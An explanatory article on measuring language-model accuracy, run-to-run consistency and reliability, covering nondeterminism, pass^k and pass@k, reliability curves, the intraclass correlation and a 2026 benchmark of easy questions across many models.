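# Accuracy, Reliability and Consistency in Language Models: How They Diverge, and When Consistency Should Decide Between Similarly Accurate Systems

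## What accuracy, consistency and reliability measure

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as many less visible products, such as contract-sorting software and customer-service agents. Buyers and researchers compare these models mainly by accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy does not measure whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow, or if the question were worded differently. Authors usually call these further properties consistency and reliability, but they disagree about what each word means.

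### How a benchmark produces an accuracy score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Each complete question is an item, graded as a whole by its final answer. Suppose a benchmark has 100 mathematics items. The tester sends each item to the model as a text input, called a prompt, and the model replies, usually with some working and then an answer. Each independent attempt at a prompt is a run. A grading program compares the final answer with the key and records 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If the marks for the 100 items add up to 90, the model's accuracy is 90%.

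Each mark is therefore based on one wording, one run and only the final answer. A model gets a 1 whether it solved the problem correctly or made two errors that happened to cancel out. A model that would answer the item correctly only two times in three can also get the same 1 as a model that would always answer it correctly. An item's success rate, p, is the probability that the model answers it correctly on a random run. A single run gives about as much information about p as one toss gives about the bias of a weighted coin. Some testers run the whole benchmark several times and average the totals, which gives a steadier estimate of accuracy but does not show whether the model failed the same items each time.

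Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases, and testers evaluate them in much the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean success rate as the dominant measure for agents. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the same work, compares running a benchmark once to testing a car once in perfect weather and then declaring it safe.

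### Why the same model gives different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. If the model gives one digit a probability of 70% and another 25%, about one run in four will contain the second digit, and the rest of the reply will build on it.

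A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top one (greedy decoding), which should remove chance from the output. Testers who wanted repeatable answers have long relied on this, but several current models no longer allow it, so their users have to accept some randomness. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn it off. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting, and Google warns that later generations will return an error. It advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of product changes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for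 any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that the company dropped the setting from its Python toolkit in August 2026.

Even where temperature 0 is available, answers can vary. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

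A model's probabilities come out of an enormous number of such additions. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. The same prompt can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic depending on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines rejects the explanation engineers often give, that the result depends on which processor core finishes first, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip with the same data gives a result that is identical to the last bit.

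Hardware also affects consistency. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces differences in output between types of GPU, the chips that run most language models, to the calculation routines that the software selects for each type. These routines add numbers in different orders.

Most of these differences are too small to change the output. They matter when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability, because a tiny shift can then change which one the model picks. In an example from Thinking Machines, replies to a request about the physicist Richard Feynman were identical until they reached his birthplace, where most continued with "Queens, New York" and a few with "New York City". After a split like this, the replies build on different text and can drift further apart. The problem is worst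 in models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in these models, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

Engineers can remove much of this numerical variation. Thinking Machines wrote routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order across GPU types, for the layers that do most of the model's arithmetic. Neither change makes a model more likely to be right. If a wrong token has the highest probability, greedy decoding with repeatable arithmetic will produce it on every run.

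Repeatable arithmetic also doesn't help when the prompt changes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails when a customer switches between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". The two phrases mean the same thing to a person, but the model receives different tokens and so computes different probabilities from the first step on. Sometimes the user cannot see the change. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the prompt template for one of their models, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date, so the same question sent on two different days became two different prompts. The resulting differences in output could be mistaken for a hardware effect.

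### Two properties called consistency

Suppose someone asks a model "What is 17 × 24?" ten times, and it replies 398 every time. The correct answer is 408.

Answer agreement, a common measure of consistency, is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, whether or not the answer is right. This model's answer agreement is 100%. Measuring agreement doesn't require an answer key, so it is easy to use on real work where the right answers are still unknown. Repeated correctness is how often a model is correct on every one of several attempts. This model's repeated correctness, which does require an answer key to measure, is 0%.

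Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that differs from both. For each task they take the share of runs that succeed, p̂, compute (2p̂ − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. They call this outcome consistency. It equals 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds, 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time, and 1 again for one on which it always fails. The measure needs an answer key, since someone has to mark each run as a success or a failure, yet it gives full credit for steady failure. It also ignores what the wrong answers were. The multiplication question shows how far the three measures can separate:

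| Ten answers to 17 × 24 | Runs giving the most frequent answer | Repeated correctness | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 every time | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 398 every time | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 408 nine times, 398 once | 90% | 0% | 0.64 |
| 408 five times, 398 five times | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Ten different wrong numbers | 10% | 0% | 1 |

Repeated correctness requires every attempt to be correct, so nine right answers out of ten count as a failure. Three correct answers in a row are easier to produce than twenty, so a score means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. Researchers often write the measure as pass^k, the probability that all k attempts are correct. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt is correct.

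Some recent papers report agreement and correctness side by side. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which compares systems that read legal documents, has separate columns for accuracy, for targets with all twelve answers correct, and for targets with the same answer all twelve times. It warns that the last group includes labels that are consistently wrong. When each question has only one correct answer, every target in the "all correct" group is also in the "same answer" group, and the difference between the two counts is the number of targets given the same wrong answer all twelve times.

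The names of these measures can mislead. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "ground-truth correctness" and "most frequent answer accuracy" over 20 runs. Despite its name, the second measures how consistently a model repeats its answer. Readers of a consistency score need to know whether the tester used an answer key. It also helps to know what the tester counted as the same answer. "408" and "four hundred and eight" should match, but someone has to decide how similar two paragraphs of legal advice must be to count as the same.

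### Repeatability, validity and reliability

Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, has long made a similar distinction between repeatability and validity. A measurement is repeatable if taking it again under the same conditions gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always read 500 grams too high give repeatable but wrong readings.

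Psychometricians call repeatability "reliability", and they give it a formula. They treat an observed score X as the sum of a "true score" T and a random error E. Provided that T and E are uncorrelated, the reliability of the scores is

Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. T has a confusing name. It is the part of the score that would recur on every occasion, whether or not it is correct. In the case of the scales, the extra 500 grams belongs to T. There is no random error, so the reliability is 1. The model that always answers 398 is in the same position: its mistake recurs, and a measure of random error cannot detect it. The dependence runs one way only, since scales whose readings jump about at random cannot be valid, while steady scales may or may not be. *When Stability Fails* (2026), which tests language models on selecting genes from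 experimental data, likewise warns that stability from run to run does not imply correctness.

AI researchers usually use "reliability" to mean more than repeatability. Rabanser and colleagues start from the everyday idea of a reliable colleague, who consistently gets things right, copes with imperfect conditions, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. They derive four corresponding dimensions from engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability concerns how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety concerns how much damage its failures do. Both matter to anyone who deploys an agent, but they are separate from how often it repeats a correct answer.

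The colleague in that everyday picture gets things right, whereas Rabanser et al. deliberately define all four dimensions of reliability so that they do not depend on raw accuracy. They want to know whether reliability improves by itself as models become more capable, and a measure that included accuracy could not show that. Their definition is less useful for someone choosing a system, who gains little from an agent that fails in the same way every time. For that purpose, reliability is how dependably a system gives correct answers across runs, wordings and related questions.

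### Choosing between 90% and 91%

Suppose that a company has to pick one of two systems, and that they score 90% and 91% on a benchmark of 100 items. The difference is one item, which each system attempted once, in one wording. Price and speed are about the same. Which system should the company use? The scores alone give it a weak reason to prefer the second, and four checks can tell it more:

- Repeat the question, sending the same prompt several times to see how often the answer stays the same and how often it is correct on every run.
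- Reword the question without changing its meaning, and see whether a correct answer survives.
- Split the question into simpler ones whose answers, put together, answer the original, and see whether the system gets those right as well.
- Inspect the reasoning, to find out whether the steps the system wrote down support the answer it gave.

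## How two systems with equal accuracy can differ in reliability

A model's expected accuracy, a, is the mean of its success rate p over all the items in the benchmark, and very different sets of success rates can have the same mean. Success rates can vary widely within a single model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that OpenAI's early coding model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

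Three invented models show how much an average can hide. Each has an expected accuracy of 80% on a benchmark of 100 items:

- Model A always solves 80 of the items and never solves the other 20.
- Model B has a success rate of 0.8 on every item.
- Model C always solves 60 items and has a success rate of 0.5 on the other 40.

A tester who ran the benchmark once would see a score near 80 from each model. Model A would score exactly 80 every time. The scores of B and C would vary between runs, with standard deviations of 4 and about 3 items respectively.

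### Succeeding every time, or at least once

If the runs are independent, the chance that k runs on the same item all succeed is p multiplied by itself k times, or pᵏ. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over the items gives the two standard measures:

pass^k = mean of pᵏ

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, both equal accuracy when k = 1. Pass@k is older and comes from programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. On the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for it, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request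 correctly for every customer.

| Model | Accuracy | pass^2 | pass@2 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 64% | 96% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 90% | 61.3% | 98.8% |

Of the three models, B is the least likely to succeed on all five attempts and the most likely to succeed on at least one. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of items with p = 1, because p^k approaches zero for any smaller p. Meanwhile, pass@k rises towards the share of items with p above 0. The limits of pass^k and pass@k are both 80% for A, while they are 0% and 100% for B, and 60% and 100% for C.

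At k = 2 the trade-off is exact. Since 1 − (1 − p)² equals 2p − p², adding p² leaves 2p, and so

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2a.

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this identity in a study that varies the wording of each question instead of repeating one prompt. It calls the two measures Access@k and Reliable@k, but the mathematics is the same. If two models are equally accurate and one is a point higher on pass^2, it must be a point lower on pass@2. For larger k, the sum of the two measures is no longer fixed. At k = 5, model B's two figures add up to only about 133%.

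The two measures can also move separately when a developer changes a model. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks in five groups, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, a further round of training that rewards successful attempts. Accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points in every group, and estimated pass^k also rose. The difference in pass@5 was within the margin of error, and the two versions had almost the same pass@20. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

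### The limits that accuracy sets

Accuracy limits pass^k to a range but doesn't determine its exact value. Because p lies between 0 and 1, pᵏ is never larger than p, so pass^k is never larger than a. For k above 1, pass^k equals a only when every success rate is 0 or 1, as in model A.

The lower limit comes from the shape of pᵏ, which curves upwards as p increases. Take two items with success rates of 1 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Their squares are 1 and 0.36, which average 0.68, whereas 0.8² is 0.64. Spreading success rates around a fixed mean always raises the average of their powers in this way (a case of Jensen's inequality), so pass^k is lowest when there is no spread at all, as in model B. The same argument applied to failures gives the limits for pass@k, with the two models at opposite ends. Altogether,

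aᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ a ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

Explanations of pass^k often give only its lower limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three runs, and adds that by ten runs pass^k falls to 0% while pass@k approaches 100%. That is roughly right for a single task, or for an agent equally likely to succeed on every task. An agent that always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 75% on both measures, regardless of the number of runs.

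Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-4o completed about 61% of simulated retail requests on one attempt, and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every request had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The agent must have handled some requests dependably and many others only sometimes.

These calculations assume independent runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs of an agent can share conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache. If those conditions affect success, an item's success rate varies from one batch of runs to the next. The argument about spread then applies within a single item, so k successes in a row are more likely than the item's average success rate would suggest.

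### The reliability curve

Faghih and colleagues plot all the success rates in what they call a reliability curve. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, R(t) is the share of items with a success rate of at least t. Model A's curve is 80% for every t above 0. Model B's stays at 100% until t = 0.8 and then drops to zero. Model C's stays at 100% until t = 0.5 and then drops to 60%, where it remains up to t = 1.

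The area under each curve is 0.8, the model's accuracy. An item with success rate p counts towards the curve at every threshold up to p, so it adds p divided by the number of items to the area. These contributions sum to the mean success rate, which is the accuracy. Models with equal accuracy therefore have equal areas under their curves, but the curves can have very different shapes.

The shape of the curves determines which model does better on repeated attempts. Suppose two models have the same accuracy and their curves cross once, with the first model's curve lower before the crossing and higher after it. Faghih and colleagues prove that the first model then has a pass^k at least as high as the second's, and a pass@k no higher, for every k. Each pair of curves among the example models crosses once, so the order on pass^k is A, C, B for every k above 1, and the order on pass@k is the reverse.

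We can see why by multiplying the height of the curve at each t by k·tᵏ⁻¹ before adding up the area. An item with success rate p then contributes pᵏ instead of p, so the weighted area is pass^k. The two unweighted areas are equal, so the first model gains as much area to the right of the crossing as it loses to the left. The weight grows with t, so the gain counts for more than the loss, and the first model has the higher pass^k. For pass@k the weight is k·(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹, which shrinks as t grows, so the second model has the higher score. Faghih and colleagues' proof uses the Karlin–Novikoff criterion, which *Variance Contracts* (2020) dates to 1963.

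When the curves cross twice, which model is better can depend on k. Suppose model D has a success rate of 0.95 on 80 items and 0.2 on the other 20, which again averages 80%. At k = 5, its pass^k is slightly higher than model C's, at 61.9% against 61.3%. At k = 10, it is well below model C's, at 47.9% against 60.0%, because model D solves no item every time. Reporting only pass^5 would therefore mislead a user who needs ten successes in a row.

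Opposite rankings are common in practice: Faghih and colleagues found them in about half of the closely matched pairs they tested with five wordings.

### The intraclass correlation

A more accurate model can have a higher pass^k than a less accurate one even if its successes are more erratic. Researchers who want to compare consistency alone therefore try to remove accuracy from the measure. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by accuracy.

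With two runs, this kind of ratio has a simple meaning, as Faghih and colleagues show: pass^2 / a is the chance that a success will repeat on a second attempt at the same item. It is 100% for model A, 80% for B and 87.5% for C. But the ratio still depends on accuracy, because it can never be lower than a. A model with a success rate of 0.95 on every item would score 0.95, although its successes are spread as evenly as B's. Stretching the possible range, from a up to 1, so that it runs from 0 to 1 removes this floor:

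(pass^2 / a − a) / (1 − a) = (mean of p² − a²) / (a − a²).

The right-hand side is the intraclass correlation (ICC), a standard measure in psychometrics. It is 1 for model A, 0 for B, and (0.70 − 0.64) / (0.80 − 0.64) = 0.375 for C.

The numerator is the variance of the success rates across items, and the denominator is the variance of a single 0-or-1 score. The ICC is therefore the psychometricians' reliability ratio, Var(T) / Var(X), with p as the true score. It also equals the chance of success after a success minus the chance of success after a failure on the same item. For model C these chances are 87.5% and 50%, so its ICC is 0.375.

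Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the ICC next to accuracy and using it as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy. They give the example of two agents that are both 73% accurate, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Rearranging the formula gives

pass^2 = a² + ICC × (a − a²),

so the two agents would succeed twice in a row on about 66% and 59% of tasks. When accuracy is exactly equal, a higher ICC always means a higher pass^2 and a lower pass@2. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency gives the same ranking in that case, since it too depends only on a and the mean of p².

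When accuracies differ, the system with the higher ICC is not always the more reliable one. Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, both with web search, on 50 questions that required searching several documents, with 64 runs each. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77.3% and an ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.5% and an ICC of 0.735. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 was less stable. But the formula implies that GPT-5 was more likely to be right twice in a row, with a pass^2 of about 68% compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

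The reason is that repeated failure raises the ICC as much as repeated success does, so swapping every success rate p for 1 − p leaves it unchanged. Suppose a developer improves model A so that it succeeds half the time on each of the 20 items it always failed, and does no worse on the rest. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and pass^5 rises slightly to 80.6%, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0.44.

The ICC also depends on the choice of items. If a tester adds 100 impossible items to model B's benchmark, its ICC rises from 0 to 0.67, although the model behaves exactly as before. Conversely, Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC may only mean that the questions differ too little in difficulty. It therefore makes little sense to compare ICCs from different benchmarks.

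Some authors also compute the ICC over something other than items. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to separate real differences between agent configurations from noise within one task. It treats the ICC as the reliability of a single run and gives the reliability of an average of n runs as

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

For model C's items, averaging five runs therefore raises the reliability from 0.375 to 0.75. This gives the tester a steadier estimate of each item's success rate, but a user who asks once still gets an answer from a single run.

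### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody can observe p directly. A tester can run an item n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures for that item as

pass^k: (c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass@k: 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The second is the share of groups with at least one success.

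*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 ways to pick eight trials out of ten, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because any eight trials must include a success. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That reading is too literal, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 would succeed eight times in a row 16.8% of the time.

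The formula is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the test. With a true success rate of 0.8, ten trials produce eight successes about 30% of the time, nine about 27% and ten about 11%. The corresponding estimates are 2.2%, 20% and 100%, and with fewer than eight successes the estimate is 0. The average, weighted by how often each estimate occurs, is 16.8%, which is the true value. An estimate for one item is very noisy when k is close to n, so it is useful only when averaged with estimates for many other items.

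The simpler formula (c/n)ᵏ overestimates pass^k on average. For example, an item with a success rate of 0.5 has a true pass^2 of 25%. If the item is run twice, the formula gives 0%, 25% or 100%, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, for an average of 37.5%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the formula in effect counts the same run more than once, as if each count were a fresh attempt.

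*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the business tasks that Milletarì and Kundu used, still reports the shortcut. It uses 20 runs per task, and the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so the authors chose the shortcut to keep those tasks visible. This is reasonable for a chart, but the shortcut tends to give higher figures than the unbiased formula. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a theorem of Kolmogorov's to show that an unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k runs, and the same theorem applies to pass^k.

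Estimates of the ICC also tend to be too high when there are few runs, because chance differences between items look like real ones. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools, Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64, settling after about 32. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* applies a correction for this bias.

The order of the calculation also matters. Milletarì and Kundu compute each measure for each item and then average the results. Averaging model C's success rates first and then taking the fifth power would give 32.8%, the same as model B, instead of 61.3%.

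Running the same tasks more times does not replace testing more tasks when the aim is to predict performance on new ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for accuracy, but accounting for their coming from only 20 tasks gave 7.3 points.

### How much room a near-tie leaves

The possible range of pass^k runs from aᵏ to a. It is narrow when accuracy is close to 100% and k is small, and it widens quickly as k grows:

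| Accuracy | Range of pass^2 | Range of pass^5 | Range of pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64–80% | 32.8–80% | 2.8–80% |
| 90% | 81–90% | 59.0–90% | 18.5–90% |
| 97% | 94.1–97% | 85.9–97% | 61.4–97% |
| 99% | 98.0–99% | 95.1–99% | 85.1–99% |

As a rule of thumb, the range of possible pass^k scores at a given accuracy is at most k − 1 times the error rate. Two systems that are both 99% accurate can differ by at most about 4 points on pass^5, so there is little to gain from measuring it. But if a job needs 16 correct answers in a row, a system with 97% accuracy could succeed anywhere from 61% to 97% of the time.

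If the 90% and 91% scores of the two systems the company is choosing between are their true accuracies, the first system's pass^5 could be anywhere from 59.0% to 90%, and the second's from 62.4% to 91%. The one-point lead in accuracy is therefore almost no help in predicting which system is more likely to be right five times out of five.

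## Asking the same question again

Two equally accurate models can differ widely in repeated correctness. Testers can't calculate the size of this difference in real models from formulas, so they have to ask each question several times and count the correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic this way, using questions that most people can answer in about a minute.

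### Easy questions that models sometimes fail

Google DeepMind published the exam in November 2026. It has 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. One prompt shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic, sorting a list, following a formatting rule, or tracking an object through a series of moves.

The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that test the same skill. In one family, the seed prompt asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letters, the vowels and the second consonants. The four prompts are related questions with different correct answers, not rewordings of one question, so a model may fail only one of them because it is slightly harder.

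Kelly and colleagues wrote the prompts between May and July 2026 and kept only those that models sometimes failed. At least one of five models had to get each seed wrong at least once in four runs, and at least one of seven models had to get each variant wrong. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, and they presumably fail less often on everyday ones. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the writing had finished, so Kelly and colleagues could not have written prompts to trip them up. But the team used the tested models' outputs in later quality checks and to decide which variant to drop from each family, so those models had some influence on the final set. Of the seven models used to screen the prompts during writing, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to share weaknesses,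 the exam will be a little harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models than for OpenAI's.

To check that the questions were easy, the researchers had four people attempt each seed once, with pen and paper but no calculator or internet. Across the 315 candidate seeds, 80.3% of their answers were correct. The researchers then kept a family only if at least three of the four people had solved its seed, and removed families with ambiguous wording or wrong answers in the key. On the 136 remaining seeds, 90.8% of the answers had been correct. Part of that rise comes from the filter, which guarantees at least 75% on every remaining seed.

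Twelve of the 18 models have a single-run accuracy above 90.8%, although the comparison with people is loose because they never saw the variants. People also never got the same question twice. A person who made random mistakes on 9.2% of attempts would get 16 right in a row only about 21% of the time. So the exam shows that models fail on questions people find easy, but it can't show that people would be more reliable under the same test.

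### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools, for a total of 3,264 runs per model. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with the key. From the six runs Kelly and colleagues estimated pass@4 and pass^4 for each prompt, with the unbiased formulas of the previous section. They then combined the four prompts of each family:

- Family pass^4 is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values. It estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four prompts four times.
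- Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of those 16 answers is right.

They call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Nearly all of the variation comes from family pass^4, since family pass@4 is at least 98.5% for every model. Here are nine of the 18 models, each at its highest reasoning setting, with 95% margins of error for the last column:

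| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 79.1% (±6.4) |
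| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% (±7.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% (±7.6) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% (±6.0) |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on accuracy and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Much of the increase comes from compounding, because a family fails if any of its 16 answers is wrong.

If every run of GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of success, independently of the others, all 16 would succeed only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure is 92.4% because the model's failures are concentrated on a few prompts.

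Kelly and colleagues use a baseline that allows for this. They take the average pass^4 of single prompts, which already includes any clustering within a prompt, and raise it to the fourth power, as if the four prompts in a family failed independently. This gives about 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, against a measured 92.4%, and 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against a measured 80.5%. Across the top 12 models, the measured figure is 1.9 to 7.8 points above the baseline, so a model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the family. Family pass^4 thus adds little information to single-prompt pass^4 and mainly magnifies the differences between models.

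When one of the top 12 models fails anything in a family, it usually fails only one prompt and gets the other three right on all six runs. Different models often fail the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, but the models gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. This suggests that some prompts are harder than others in the same family, even though the researchers had checked that they tested the same skill.

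### Constant and occasional failures

A model can score below 16 out of 16 because it always fails one of the prompts or because it fails occasionally. Kelly and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from prompts it got right on some runs and wrong on others.

The split is very different for the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 runs. Only one pattern fits all its published scores, in which it failed 11 prompts on all six runs, one prompt on five runs, and two prompts once each. The 12 prompts it failed at least five times lie in nine families, which account for 6.6 of the 7.6 points missing from its family pass^4. The two single failures account for the remaining point. At its highest setting, then, GPT-6.2 Astra hardly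 varies from run to run on this exam, so a tester would find nearly all of those 12 prompts by running every prompt once.

GPT-6.2 Sol, a sister model, has a slightly higher pass@4 than GPT-6.2 Astra and a lower pass^4, so it can solve a few more of the questions but repeats its successes less often. These differences are small compared with their margins of error.

These details weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Kelly and colleagues argue that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability, since family pass@4 is close to 100%. But a model can score 100% on that measure by solving only one of the four different questions in each family, even if it always fails the other three. Pass@4 on single prompts is a fairer test of whether a model can answer a particular question, and for the top five models it is 97% to 98%. Most of their remaining failures are on questions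 they almost never get right.

A constant failure can also come from a mistake in the answer key. To check, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible. That is too few to explain the overall pattern, but with only 136 families, a wrong key for even one prompt could lower a model's family pass^4 by up to 0.7 points.

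About 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. The text-only scores are therefore more relevant to a company that only processes text.

### Pairs with nearly the same accuracy

Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra both score 96.8% on accuracy, with 104 and 103 failed runs respectively. On family pass^4, Gemini 4 Neon leads 85.8% to 83.4%, a difference of about three families.

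The data don't show a clear difference between the two models, so they give a buyer no good reason to prefer either. Each score has a margin of error of 5.8 points, and if the two errors were independent, the difference would have a margin of about 8 points. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, family by family, could be more precise, but Kelly and colleagues don't report one. Even with that comparison, the margin would fall below 2.4 points only if the two models' family scores had a correlation above about 0.9, meaning that they failed almost exactly the same families.

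GPT-6.1 Sol is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy, by 96.1% to 95.6%, but behind on family pass^4, by 79.1% to 80.5%. Gemini 4 Carbon gave 19 more wrong answers, but its lower pass@4 suggests that it concentrated them on fewer prompts. Theory predicts this pattern when one of two similar models fails more steadily than the other. However, Gemini 4 Carbon's 1.4-point lead on family pass^4 is only about two families, and each score has a margin of error of 6.4 points, so another set of similar questions could easily reverse that order.

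Some other pairs have similar accuracy but differ in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra is only one point more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, which is within the margin of error, but its family pass^4 is 9 points higher, which exceeds the margin of about 7 points for two independent scores. The two models have almost the same pass@4, so the improvement comes from fewer occasional failures.

The gap is wider between two weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5, one of 11 further models tested for reference, has an accuracy of 66.6% and a pass@4 of 76.2%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has 68.7% and 83.6%. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 gets all 16 answers right 32.9% of the time, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the margin of error for that difference is about 10 points. On questions like these, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would be better for someone who could check the answers and retry, and Claude Sonnet 5 for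 someone who needed every answer to be right. These examples need some caution because the 29 models form 406 pairs, and a few large differences will arise by chance.

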